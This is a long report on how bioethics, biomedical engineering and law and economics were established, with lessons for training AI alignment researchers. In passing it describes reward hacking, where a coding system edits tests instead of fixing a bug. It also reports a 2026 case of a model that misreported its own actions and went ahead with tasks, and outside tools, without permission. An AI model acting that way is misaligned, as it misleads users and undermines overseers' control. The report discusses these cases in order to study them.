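# Attempts to found new engineering disciplines and their lessons for training AI alignment researchers

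## What a discipline consists of and how to judge an attempt to found one

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking whether they do. It is part of AI safety, which *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) initially defines, in simple terms, as all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. Alignment has researchers, funders and training courses, but unlike older fields, it so far has few degrees or departments and little agreement on what a newcomer must learn. Other fields once lacked these too, and in several of them people deliberately set out to create them. The results of those efforts are the best available evidence on whether this works.

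### What alignment researchers do

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) splits AI alignment into two connected problems, specifying how an AI system ought to behave and steering it to behave that way. Much of the technical work goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), that paper turned philosophers' worries about very capable AI into five research problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing the task, as when a coding program edits the tests instead of fixing the bug. Another is scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work that is too long or difficult for them to check. A researcher might train a model to misbehave in a known way and then see whether a colleague's detection method catches it. Other researchers study a model's internal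 computations (interpretability) or design restrictions that hold even when a system works against them (control).

The argument for more alignment researchers is that companies are giving AI systems longer tasks with less supervision, while the methods for aligning and monitoring those systems are still imperfect and few people know how to improve them. Newcomers need close supervision before they can contribute much. A common way into the field is a fellowship programme, a funded placement of weeks or months in which a newcomer does research under a mentor. The supply of researchers therefore depends partly on how many newcomers experienced researchers can supervise in a year.

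Alignment researchers are judged largely by personal reputation, where other fields rely more on diplomas. Outsiders have little besides the opinions of other alignment researchers to tell them whether a given researcher is competent. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who described a close-knit community with shared jargon, a heavy reliance on trust, and more influence on policy than its size would suggest. They also saw a risk of intellectual monoculture.

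### Disciplines, professions and credentials

A discipline is a field with its own body of knowledge, its own teaching posts and a way of training successors. In chemistry, for example, chemists hold the professorships, write the textbooks and supervise the doctoral students who will replace them. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that a discipline's boundary affects which researchers count as experts and who gets a hearing in public debate. It adds that people often treat some research on AI harms as marginal to AI safety, although that research fits the simple definition of AI safety.

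A profession is an occupation whose members claim a kind of work as their own because they have special training. Pharmacists, for instance, claim the dispensing of medicines. The boundaries of this concept are also vague. *The professions as an object of study* (2008), a post on the blog Understanding Society, treats a profession as an overlap of skill, knowledge, credentials, association and prestige, and raises the question of whether an opera singer, who earns a living by a rare skill, has enough of these to qualify. A field can be a discipline without being a profession. Medieval history, for example, has professorships and doctoral students, but amateurs are free to write it too.

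People often confuse accreditation, certification and licensing. Accreditation is outside approval of a degree programme, as when an engineering board inspects and approves a university's civil engineering course. Certification is a credential that a professional body gives to a person. It is usually voluntary: a project manager can take an exam to become certified, but an uncertified one may still get the same job. A licence is legal permission to practise, granted by a state, and a doctor who treats patients without one breaks the law. Accreditors and examiners often check programmes and candidates against a formal body of knowledge, which is an agreed written statement of what a practitioner should know.

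### Three accounts of how new fields take hold

*Social factors in the origins of a new science* (Ben-David and Collins, 1966) argues that experimental psychology arose through "role hybridization", in which a person trained in one field takes a post in another, brings the old methods along, and so creates a new kind of job. Its model is Wilhelm Wundt, who trained as a physiologist and assisted Hermann von Helmholtz at Heidelberg but did not get Helmholtz's post when it fell vacant in 1871. He moved to a chair of philosophy at Zürich and in 1875 to another at Leipzig, where he applied the experimental methods of physiology to questions about the mind that philosophers had handled until then. Leipzig recognised his room of equipment as a laboratory in 1879, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Maximilian Wundt* he eventually sponsored 186 doctoral dissertations.

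The theory predicts that good ideas go unused until somebody can make a career of them, and that new fields start where people with a strong method can get secure posts in a field that lacks it. *Academic Politics in the History of Science* (1980), a history of German experimental psychology, calls it "most doubtful" that this interpretation applies beyond Wundt. Even Wundt's assistants had mixed success. Of the seventeen he had had by 1909, five ended up teaching at Leipzig and four abroad, and only three obtained permanent positions at other German-speaking universities.

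The sociologist Andrew Abbott argues in *The System of Professions* (1988) that occupations compete for jurisdiction, meaning accepted authority over a kind of work. A contest begins when social or technical change weakens one group's authority or creates work that no group yet controls. According to a 2019 review also titled *The system of professions*, for example, psychotherapists took work from the clergy, while lawyers and accountants settled on a division of labour. Abbott argues that abstract knowledge lets a group keep and extend its jurisdiction. Beauticians can get licences and estate agents can write a code of ethics, but only a group with an abstract system of knowledge can redefine its problems and claim new ones, as medicine did with alcoholism. The example of librarians is a warning to anyone drafting a body of knowledge, because after they reduced cataloguing to rules, the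 work passed down to clerical staff.

Abbott's theory predicts that a new field will do best where an older one has neglected some work or lost control of it. Readers can use it to tell where a contest between fields is likely, but not who will win, because the theory has many variables and no formula for weighting them.

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) treated new fields much like political movements, as collective efforts to pursue a research programme against resistance from other scholars.

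1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people in a field are unhappy with its main tendencies.
2. It is more likely to succeed when it can get key resources, such as research money, jobs and prestige.
3. It is more likely to succeed the more places it has where members can spend time with possible recruits, for example laboratories, conferences, research retreats and departments.
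4. Its success depends on presenting its ideas in a way that connects with what people in the existing fields already care about.

These are sensible, though perhaps a little too easy to agree with. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) objects that they list favourable conditions but give little detail on how particular institutions and networks brought about particular changes. Scott Frickel was also modest about them. In an interview published as *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014), he compared the theory to a recipe for changing a field and said that the product was still under development.

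The accounts overlap, but each would lead a founder with one grant to start differently. Ben-David and Collins would suggest endowing a chair and filling it from outside. A reader of Abbott would first look for decisions that no existing profession wants to take responsibility for. Frickel and Gross would suggest funding a well-known dissenter and a summer school. All of them explain how a field gains posts, authority and followers, but none explains whether its members get better at the work. Frickel thinks the ideas that win are those whose champions organise support for them, and that the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken.

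### Two tests of durable expertise

Because of that gap, this report judges a new field by two tests and calls its expertise durable if it passes both. A field passes the survival test if it still trains people after its founders and first funders are gone. It passes the performance test if the people it trains get better results than comparable untrained people.

Whether a discipline survives and whether its training works are separate questions, as an invented case shows. Suppose that in 1980 a charity decides that cities need experts in finding leaks in old water mains. It pays for chairs of "pipe diagnostics" at six universities and starts a journal. By 2020 the charity has closed and the founders have retired, but thirty universities teach the subject because water companies are used to asking for the degree. One city then sends a hundred graduates and a hundred plumbers, matched for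 age and school marks, to survey the same streets. Each group finds six leaks in ten, so the degree has added nothing that the city can measure. In another town, a retired engineer has taught a dozen plumbers a way of listening to pipes that finds nine leaks in ten. Nobody pays for a successor, and the skill disappears with the people who learned it.

The matching matters because universities select able people. If the city had compared its graduates with whoever turned up, the graduates might well have done better for that reason alone. Any course that selects its students carefully will have impressive alumni, whatever it teaches.

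Leaks are also easy to count, but in alignment people disagree about what a good result is. *Mind the Gap!* describes how researchers often use benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as proxies for whether a system's behavior is acceptable, which critics call "safetywashing". Until people agree on how to tell whether a system is aligned, it will be hard to say which researchers are good at aligning one.

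### The cases and the limits of what they can show

Most of the historical evidence comes from seven attempts. Bioethics and the field of law and economics are not engineering, but their founders used much the same tools, and historians have covered both well.

| Field | Founding years | Main tool | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | 1960s–1970s | Research centres for questions that doctors had neglected | Standard part of American medical education |
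| Biomedical engineering | 1960s–2000s | Foundation grants for departments and posts | Established engineering degree |
| Law and economics | 1940s–1980s | Economics courses for law professors and judges; centres at law schools | Part of the mainstream in American law schools |
| Cybernetics | 1940s–1950s | Meetings across disciplines | Ideas widely absorbed; very few posts or programmes |
| Systems engineering | 1940s–1990s | Written body of knowledge drawn from existing practice | Recognised specialty with voluntary certification |
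| Safety engineering | 1910s–1970s | Laws, accreditation and certificates | Established occupation |
| A new branch of engineering for AI (Australian National University) | From 2017 | A new master's curriculum | Within the university's School of Cybernetics since 2021 |

Seven cases are too few to give a success rate, and these seven are not a fair sample. They are included partly because somebody wrote their histories, and people write histories of fields that mattered. A degree that closed after four years leaves little more than old course catalogues. Theories of how disciplines develop have the same bias. Schramm's *Genese und „Verschwinden“ der Kybernetik*, a review of the literature on the rise and disappearance of cybernetics, finds that the standard models do not accommodate a field with that history. Frickel and Gross did include negative cases, but Frickel himself says that a case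 study gives rich detail about one instance without producing generalizable knowledge, and he wants explicit comparisons across disciplines and countries.

A single case can still refute a claim that something is necessary. If a field has lasted for decades without a licence, a licence is not essential. A well-documented case can also show step by step how a tool worked, which helps in judging whether someone else could take the same steps. It cannot show how much the tool contributed, because other things were changing too.

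*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser 2017) is the most direct precedent for learning from such cases with AI in mind. Luke Muehlhauser, who also interviewed Frickel, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. He collected candidate cases from the funder's earlier work on the history of philanthropy, a published almanac of American giving, and colleagues' suggestions. He chose among them mainly by how much they resembled research on risks from advanced AI, as the funder saw it in mid-2016, and by how good the available sources were. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly but described his other case studies as quicker and more impressionistic.

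Muehlhauser's main finding is that people have already tried most of the obvious methods for building up a young field, and that those methods often work. For academic research he lists workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for proposals. A founder therefore need not invent new methods. But "often" is an impression, because Muehlhauser did not count the workshops and fellowships that led nowhere, and a search that begins with the history of philanthropy will over-represent grants that somebody thought worth remembering. He also found that fields differ hugely in who paid, how actively the funders steered, and how much of the growth came from deliberate effort.

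Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics that began with a small gathering in 1938, shows how hard these are to separate. Its leaders spent decades cultivating academics and writers, and when the stagflation of the 1970s discredited the rival doctrine, their ideas were ready. But Muehlhauser suspects that the biggest single reason for their success may have been that the ideas suited big business and the wealthy, who could afford to spread them. A field without such backers might take all the same steps and achieve much less.

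The failures are no easier to interpret. Cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom with tiny machines) both grew very slowly. In both fields, advocates courted the public before doing much technical work and dismissed scientists in neighboring fields, who then shut them out. Muehlhauser thinks this may have stunted both fields, but he is very uncertain, because doubts about whether the technologies were feasible could explain the slow growth on their own.

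## How bioethics took over a kind of work that others had neglected

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as when doctors may switch off a ventilator or what researchers must tell the people they experiment on. In the United States, doctors long answered such questions themselves. During the 1970s and 1980s, commissions, courts and medical schools came to rely instead on a new group of specialists, many of them trained as philosophers or theologians. In Abbott's terms, these specialists gained jurisdiction over medical ethics. Muehlhauser thinks this happened in large part because doctors had neglected the subject.

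### What doctors had left undone

The historian Robert Baker, whose *Before Bioethics* (2013) Muehlhauser quotes at length, writes that from 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its code of ethics by his own moral sense. Medical schools did little more. In a 1972 survey of 102 schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics, and 15 offered no teaching on it.

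Meanwhile, the ethical questions in medicine were getting harder. A device called the Scribner shunt made long-term kidney dialysis possible, and in 1961 a committee in Seattle began choosing which patients would get it. *Forming Bioethics* (Piarulli, 2012) reports that the bioethicist Albert Jonsen dates the field's birth from that committee. Other historians put more weight on 1966, when Henry Beecher of Harvard Medical School published twenty-two examples of researchers who had risked their subjects' lives without informed consent.

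Some doctors wanted outside help. Stevens (2014), in *The History of Bioethics*, describes how an international congress of anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII in 1957 when doctors should stop trying to resuscitate a patient. At a national congress on medical ethics in 1966, a speaker told colleagues that the problems raised by new treatments were theological, social and legal rather than medical. The newcomers did not have to impose themselves, because individual doctors were already asking for advice that their own association declined to give.

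### Scholars at work before the demand came

Jonsen calls the 1960s "the decade of conferences". Scholars from several fields met to discuss the new medicine, but hardly anyone worked on its ethics full time. That changed in 1969, when the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded what became the Hastings Center, in New York. They turned down university affiliation and at first refused corporate money to stay independent. Stevens reports that their first funds were a loan from Callahan's mother. By the end of the first year they had grants from John D. Rockefeller III, the Rockefeller Foundation, the donor Elizabeth Dollard and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency.

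The center hired researchers, ran workshops, invited visiting scholars and started *The Hastings Center Report*, which soon became the field's leading journal. In 1971 Callahan counted about ten inquiries a day about the center's work. The budget doubled every year until 1974 and reached $1 million by 1977.

The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened at Georgetown University in 1971 with money from the Kennedy Foundation. Within three years it had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its staff built a research library and edited an encyclopedia of bioethics. The foundation also paid for medical ethics programmes at Harvard's School of Public Health in 1972 and the University of Wisconsin's medical school in 1973. Muehlhauser roughly estimates that the whole field received $10–20 million in early funding, from the late 1960s through the 1970s.

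The government's demand for experts came a little later. The first of a series of federal bioethics commissions met in 1974, and in 1978 it issued the Belmont Report, which set out principles and guidelines for research on human subjects. The report's main author, Tom Beauchamp, was a philosopher who had joined the Kennedy Institute in 1973 or 1974, so the commission could draw on someone already employed to think about such questions. A university that had waited for the commission before hiring its first bioethicist would probably have been too late to influence it.

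In *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2011), the sociologist John Evans gives the government an even larger part. In his account, theologians dominated the early debates, and bioethicists displaced them as the government slowly became the main consumer of ethical arguments. A review of the book in Commonweal finds it ironic that theologians had won some authority from doctors and scientists by putting their ideas into secular language, which left theology with little to contribute.

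### A textbook for an empty market

In 1979 Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. In their method, now called principlism, the reader weighs four principles: autonomy (respecting people's own decisions), nonmaleficence (not harming them), beneficence (doing them good) and justice (treating people fairly). If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that would save her life, for example, autonomy counts in favour of accepting the refusal and beneficence counts against it. A doctor and a chaplain who disagree about the case can use the principles to describe it in the same terms, though the principles do not settle it.

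The book came out at a good time. Publishers had no reason to produce an ethics textbook while no medical school required the subject. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics in the first two years, and Baker argues that teachers who now needed a text found this one already in print. A generation of students then learned to discuss ethics in terms of the four principles instead of the medical association's code. Piarulli thinks the book mattered because people could apply it to real cases, whether or not its theory was correct. Several other early books also offered frameworks, and no framework, including this book's, won over the whole field.

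Callahan had asked for something like principlism and came to regret it. *Strategic Ambiguity* (Schütz, 2023) compares his founding 1973 essay, "Bioethics as a Discipline", with his later reflections. In the essay, Callahan wrote that at some point the talking has to stop and a doctor has to choose, and he called for an urgent search for shared principles that could give quick and workable answers. Decades later he described principlism as "the main reductionist agent" in bioethical thinking, because it drew attention away from larger questions, such as what advances in biology would do to society.

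Money was part of the reason. In 1971, an official at the federal health department warned the Hastings Center that administrators would take little interest in analysis that did not resolve problems. The center's second journal, *Hastings Center Studies*, founded for longer and more reflective work, closed in 1974 after two volumes. Callahan later said that the broader kind of bioethics had always been harder to fund.

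### How the work became permanent

Hospitals then began setting up ethics committees, groups usually made up of staff from several occupations that advise on difficult cases and policies. Baker cites a 1983 survey in which only 4.3% of more than 400 hospitals with over 200 beds had one. Most of those committees dated from about 1977, the year after a New Jersey court ruled on whether doctors could take Karen Quinlan, an unconscious young woman, off her ventilator. A presidential commission then encouraged other hospitals to follow and published a model bill for setting up committees. By 1985, 60% of hospitals had one. Differences in counting may explain part of the increase, but hospitals were clearly adopting committees fast.

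By Baker's account, the main American hospital accreditor introduced a standard in 1988 that required an ethics committee or something equivalent. Lorenz Faihs, in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, dates the requirement for all accredited hospitals to 1992. By either date, most hospitals had already acted. Most medical schools likewise required an ethics course by 1984, well before their national association made knowledge of ethical theories and principles a learning goal in 1998. These rules brought in the remaining institutions and made the subject hard to drop later. They did not create the field, and probably could not have, since in 1972 there was no standard course to require.

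### Neglect, luck or a convenient choice

Baker's explanation rests on a comparison with Europe, where doctors had the same new machines and faced the same moral problems. Britain's National Health Service quietly limited dialysis to younger patients without involving bioethicists. The Royal Dutch Medical Association negotiated the terms of euthanasia directly with the legal authorities. Baker argues that medical societies in both countries had never stopped making authoritative statements about ethics, so governments dealt with those societies, and aspiring bioethicists remained second-tier authorities.

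This is good evidence that technology alone does not explain bioethics. It is weaker evidence that neglect was the decisive cause, because the countries differed in other ways. A national health service can ration treatment with less publicity than private hospitals can. America also had rich foundations willing to pay for ethics centres, and Callahan thought the field succeeded partly because its principles suited a liberal society. Scandal, another common explanation, fits the dates poorly. The best-known case is the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left many Black men with syphilis untreated. Stevens notes that it came to wide public attention only in 1972, after the first two centres had opened.

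Muehlhauser writes that the funders did most of the obvious things and "got lucky" in how much came of them. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without their money, though he says it is hard to know. Luck and neglect could both explain the field's growth. The neglect was visible at the time, since a simple survey in 1972 showed that medical schools were not requiring their students to take an ethics course. But nobody could have known in 1969 that a federal commission would meet five years later or that the Quinlan case would reach the courts. A founder can look for neglected work but has little control over when a government will suddenly want experts.

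Another explanation is less flattering. In the 1950s and 1960s, writers such as Lewis Mumford and Herbert Marcuse were attacking the politics of science itself and had large audiences. Stevens argues that bioethics helped to defuse such criticism by turning political objections into ethical questions that officials could handle with guidelines and review committees. On this view, the medical and political establishment accepted bioethicists partly because they asked for less than the radicals did. This would explain why officials chose this group of outsiders over others, which Baker's theory does not. But it is hard to test. Stevens admits that historians have done little systematic archival work, and most accounts of how the field began come from bioethicists themselves or from social scientists, some of whom worked closely with them.

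### Who does the work now

Bioethics has clearly survived as a field. In 2008 all 59 medical schools in one dataset required coursework in it, and *Health care ethics programs in U.S. Hospitals* estimates that 97.1% of American general hospitals have some kind of ethics programme. These figures don't show who does the daily work.

Much of that work is ethics consultation, which means advising on a dispute or doubt about a particular patient's care, for instance when a family wants to continue a treatment that the doctors consider futile. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey from 2017 and 2018 in which 462 of 600 randomly sampled general hospitals took part. Ellen Fox had led a similar survey in 1999–2000, so the two can be compared.

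| Ethics consultation in US general hospitals | 2000 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultants who are doctors | 34% | 24% |
| Consultants who are nurses | 31% | 23% |
| Consultants with a bioethics degree or fellowship | 5% | 8% |
| Consultants who learned without direct supervision | 45% | 41% |
| Estimated consultations a year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Median consultations per hospital a year | 3 | 3 |
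| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19% |

The rise from 5% to 8% is not statistically significant. In the later survey, philosophers made up 2.8% of consultants, and people described as ethicists or bioethicists made up 2.0%. An estimated 27,000 people did the work, mostly in small teams or committees, and a typical case involved about four of them. Even a consultant who joined every case at the median hospital would have worked on only three in a year, which is little practice for a skill that many consultants had learned on their own.

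The 8% makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because it is an average across hospitals that counts a tiny service as much as a large one. Services in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds had a median of one consultation a year. In hospitals with 500 or more beds, the median was 32, and an average of between one and two members of the service had completed a bioethics degree or fellowship. Most patients who get a consultation are therefore probably in hospitals with better-trained staff than the average suggests. In *After 20 Years, Concerns About Hospital Ethics Consultation Services Remain* (2021), Fox told the Greenwall Foundation that academic bioethicists had developed most of the improvement efforts and had not necessarily aimed them at small hospitals.

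Bioethics took over only part of the work. Bioethicists wrote the textbook and supplied the vocabulary, but doctors, nurses, social workers and chaplains still give most of the advice.

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's professional body, has tried to close this gap by certifying consultants. It first experimented with having trained raters judge portfolios of candidates' past consultations. In 2018 it began a certification programme with an exam, and ASBH's *Healthcare Ethics Consultant-Certified Program* describes the credential as "affirming basic competence". *More Than 300 Clinical Ethicists Have Earned HEC-C Credential* (2020) gives the total after nearly two years, only about 1% of the people Fox and her colleagues estimated were doing consultations. Take-up is much higher among committed specialists. In *It's Worth What You Can Sell It for*, a survey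 of 133 working clinical ethicists, 28.6% held the certificate.

However, nobody needs the credential to practise. Bioethics Today's *One Letter Apart* points out that clinical ethics consultants generally have no licence and that no licensing board controls who may use such credentials. An employer or patient confused by two similar sets of initials has no regulator to ask.

### The dispute over the field's authority

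Evans thinks the profession has worked well in hospitals and research, but he sees a crisis in its work advising governments on policy. The four principles suit a hospital, where most people broadly accept them. But citizens disagree about the values at stake in embryo research or human genetic engineering, and experts who simply apply the four principles leave out religious convictions that many people hold. Those people then turn to activism, and politicians treat bioethicists as partisans. Conservatives largely dismissed the findings of two federal panels on such questions, and liberals publicly attacked President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics.

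Evans had made a related argument in an earlier book on human genetic engineering. According to Ritola's summary in *Playing God?*, professions competed for jurisdiction, and as a side effect public debate narrowed from what the technology was for to how people should use it.

Evans wants bioethicists to stop recommending policy based on their own principles. They would instead work with social scientists to find out what values citizens hold, then help officials apply those values. A bioethicist who reviewed the book in Commonweal calls it exceptionally insightful and objects only mildly, to losing the title of bioethicist at a sociologist's suggestion. Stevens describes how other bioethicists have instead called for a "progressive bioethics" to counter conservative influence, which is more or less the partisan contest that Evans wants the profession to escape.

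Scholars also disagree about what bioethicists should do in hospitals. Evans praises clinical bioethicists for clarifying values and mediating between others, but Frush and Curlin (2026) argue in *Who am I to Say?* that consultants should learn to give directive counsel, telling people what they ought to do. Many already do. In the survey by Fox and colleagues, consultation services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases on average.

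Evans's account of the problem is more convincing than his solution. A survey can show that 60% of citizens hold one value and 40% another, but somebody still has to decide how much the minority's view should count. If bioethicists made that decision, they would soon face the same complaints about their authority.

### Who decides whether an AI model is safe enough to release

AI raises a similar question about who judges whether a new model is safe enough to release. It could be the developer, a government institute that tests models, or an independent evaluator. So far the developer usually decides.

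In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns that researchers raised during internal testing. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

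OpenAI made a safety judgement and gave up a product because of it, which Zeff calls rare for a major developer. It behaved more like the European medical societies, which kept their authority by using it, than like the American Medical Association, which stayed silent. If other developers do the same, outside experts may find less neglected work to take over than American bioethicists did.

But OpenAI also chose the tests and set the standard for passing them. Outsiders cannot learn from its announcement how much deception it would have accepted, or whether a stricter examiner would have passed the previous model. An independent evaluator has no product to sell, but usually needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. A government institute can have state authority, but it needs staff who understand the evidence well enough to challenge the company that produced it.

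The examples of the Hastings Center and the Kennedy Institute suggest that, before anyone gives them formal power, outside researchers could work out release standards that an official can apply and keep people employed full time to improve them. A future commission would then have something to adopt. Callahan's regrets are a reason to take care over the first version, because it may stay in use for decades.

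Evans's objection would apply to alignment researchers as well. They can measure how often a model misreports its own actions, but how often is acceptable depends on how people weigh the possible harm against the model's usefulness. Training in alignment gives nobody special authority to make that judgment.

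## How money for posts and retraining built biomedical engineering and law and economics

A funder who wants more people in a field can create posts for specialists, as the early donors to bioethics did, or retrain professionals who already have jobs. From 1976 to 2006 the Whitaker Foundation paid for posts in biomedical engineering, which applies engineering to medicine to make products such as artificial joints and scanners. Over much of the same period Henry Manne, a law professor, ran two- or three-week economics courses for other law professors, and later for judges.

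### First grants for young engineers

Uncas Whitaker, an engineer and lawyer who had built a large electrical connector company, died in 1975 and left money for a foundation. According to Philanthropy Roundtable, which writes admiringly of donors, engineers with medical projects had no obvious place to apply for funding at the time. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, regularly rejected proposals with a lot of engineering, saying they belonged at the National Science Foundation (NSF). The NSF thought engineering proposals with a lot of medicine should go to NIH. Most universities also opposed mixing the two subjects.

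The foundation gave research grants to people at the start of their academic careers. One of them, Peter Ma, who worked on scaffolds for growing cartilage, was "not prepared to compete in the NIH arena" when he got his grant, and later received NIH funding (Bloom 2005, *A catalyst of the bioengineering field plans its farewell*). The grant let a newcomer produce the results that a larger funder wanted to see before supporting the work.

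Darrell Irvine received one of the last of these grants in 2003. By then NIH had an institute for biomedical engineering, but Irvine still thought NIH would have been extremely unlikely to fund someone with so little data. The problem was therefore partly that two agencies had neglected the field and partly that new researchers in any field lack a track record, which a new federal institute does not change.

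### Departments at shared cost

A grant to one engineer does not create a permanent job. In UT Austin's *Two Faculty Members Reflect on Department's 10th Anniversary*, Christine Schmidt recalls that the university's graduate programme in biomedical engineering did not control hiring. She and her colleagues knew they needed an institute or a department. They moved towards a department because Whitaker was funding new ones, though her colleague Ken Diller also mentions NSF money as a reason.

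Whitaker made much larger awards to universities for this purpose. The University of Michigan received $3 million for a biomedical engineering department and research centre, through a programme that began in 1989 and had by then chosen only eight universities (University of Michigan, *$3 million for biomedical engineering department, research center*). Johns Hopkins also received grants (Washington Examiner, *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*), and Boston University was one of three winners of a "Leadership Award" (BU Today, *A milestone for biomedical engineering*). In the years before it closed, the foundation also paid for buildings, as with a $5 million award to Purdue (Purdue University, *Purdue BME Receives Special $5M Award from Whitaker Foundation*, 2003).

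| University | Whitaker award | What it helped to pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | $3 million | A new department and a research centre |
| Johns Hopkins | $17 million (1998) | A building and 10 new faculty members |
| Boston University | $14 million (2001) | A building, laboratories and 12 new faculty members |
| Purdue | $5 million (2003) | A building |

Boston University added $18 million of its own. Its twelve recruits held secondary appointments in eight other departments, including physics and ophthalmology, which gave those departments a stake in biomedical engineering. The department's chairman said the catch was that they had to finish everything in five years. That period ended on 30 June 2006, the day the foundation closed, and the university then had to pay the professors even if it found no other donor.

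### What $710 million bought

Whitaker had not wanted an organisation in his name to last indefinitely. In 1991 the governing committee decided to spend all the foundation's money and close it in 2006. This allowed the foundation to raise its annual spending from $14 million to between $60 million and $70 million (Wilson, *Whitaker Uses Endowment to Advance Healing*).

In all, the foundation awarded $805 million, over $710 million of it for biomedical engineering. It gave research grants to close to 1,500 faculty members and fellowships to over 400 graduate students. The awards helped universities put up 13 buildings. In the foundation's last ten years, the number of biomedical engineering departments in the United States almost tripled, to about 75.

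Sources disagree about how many of those departments Whitaker helped to create. The Washington Examiner says Whitaker funded new departments at 30 universities but does not explain the count. Purdue University gives 38, counting universities that established departments with help from one series of grants, the Leadership-Development Awards. Neither figure shows how many departments exist only because of Whitaker. The total grew from about 25 departments to 75, so even if all 38 date from that decade, about a dozen universities created departments without such an award.

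### How much would have happened anyway

Universities were teaching biomedical engineering from about 1960, well before the foundation existed. *BME education after Whitaker*, a talk from the foundation's last years, lists it as only one of four reasons for the field's growth. The others were new technology, better understanding of biology, and students who wanted challenging work with visible benefits. A University of Rochester press release likewise attributes the boom in such programmes to idealism among students leaving high school. Universities tend to expand subjects that students ask for, even when no foundation funds them.

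The government was also becoming interested. NIH's new institute dates from 2002 and had a budget of nearly $297 million in 2006, more than four times Whitaker's typical annual spending in its later years. Federal money might therefore have built the field a few years later without Whitaker. But according to Bloom's article, Whitaker drew so much attention to the field that other funders followed, though one of the article's main sources was the foundation's communications director.

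The awards are hard to evaluate because the foundation chose strong applicants. It reserved its Leadership Awards for universities that had "already demonstrated national leadership" in the subject, and their programs would probably have grown without the money. Comparing the winners with universities that narrowly lost would give much better evidence than the totals. Philanthropy Roundtable's claim that Whitaker "essentially invented" the field as a discipline is therefore too strong. The Texas case supports the more modest claim that the money led universities to create departments sooner and made professors choose a department when they might have settled for an institute.

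### After the foundation closed

Some grantees expected the closure to do harm. Raimond Winslow of Johns Hopkins told the Washington Examiner that, together with tight NIH budgets, it could have a "tremendously chilling effect on biomedical research". *BME education after Whitaker* was more optimistic. It predicted that good graduate students would find other support and that new programmes would open more slowly, which might even be good. It expected people to miss the research grants for young faculty most.

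Twenty years later biomedical engineering is an established degree, so it has passed the survival test. The foundation's totals do not show whether its graduates found the jobs they had trained for. According to the same talk, most graduates would work in industry, while the programmes were becoming more oriented towards research. Professors who had won their posts with research grants were teaching students who would mostly design products for companies. A foundation that pays a university to open a department cannot make manufacturers prefer its graduates to mechanical or electrical engineers.

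### A summer school for law professors

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to predict the effects of legal rules, such as whether a heavier penalty deters a crime that the police rarely detect. One of its founding posts came about by accident. Manne (1993) recounts that the economist Aaron Director looked for a job at the University of Chicago in 1947 but lacked the doctorate that its economics department required. His friends got him a place at the law school instead, where an economist had recently died. Director brought a strong method into a field that lacked one, much as Ben-David and Collins would predict. He read antitrust opinions and found that the judges' economics was often faulty.

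An economist at a single law school can reach only a limited number of people. ProMarket's *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (2025) describes how Manne's first attempt to bring economists and legal scholars together failed but laid the foundations for later success. In 1971 he tried a summer school, which participants nicknamed "Pareto in the Pines" after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Distinguished economists taught microeconomics to 25 law professors for three and a half weeks, later cut to two. The economists did not try to apply the material to law. Each professor received Richard Posner's textbook on the economics of law and had to work out the connection.

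Because these professors already had secure posts, Manne did not need to persuade any university to create one. A professor of contract law could go home and teach the same course differently that autumn. By Manne's count, close to 600 law professors had attended by 1993, and every major law school had at least one professor with this training. In *The Manne Programs in Economics for Federal Judges*, Butler (1999) gives a total of over 1,000 professors, which seems to include economists who took a parallel course in law.

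Manne also had good timing. Gindis and Medema (2026) argue in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* that his enterprise would have failed without a widespread demand for social science in law schools. The rival "law and society" movement, which applied sociology to law, had not met that demand, so Manne, like the early bioethicists, had found work that others had neglected.

### Teaching economics to judges

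In 1976 Manne offered the same kind of course to federal judges, although he did not know any. He hoped for 25 and got 19. His centre paid for them to spend two and a half weeks at a resort in Florida, where their teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. At group meals the instructors sat at different tables to steer the conversation towards economics. From the following year, when Manne cut the course to two weeks, he had more applicants than places. By 1990 about 40% of sitting federal judges had attended.

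The share then fell to about 30%, because many graduates had left the bench, Congress had created more judgeships, and fewer judges applied. Butler, who once directed Manne's centre, offers several explanations for the drop in applications, including working spouses, a heavier load of criminal cases and political distrust among President Clinton's appointees. He suspects the most important may be that younger judges had already learned some economics in law school, often from professors of the kind Manne had trained, and so had less need of retraining.

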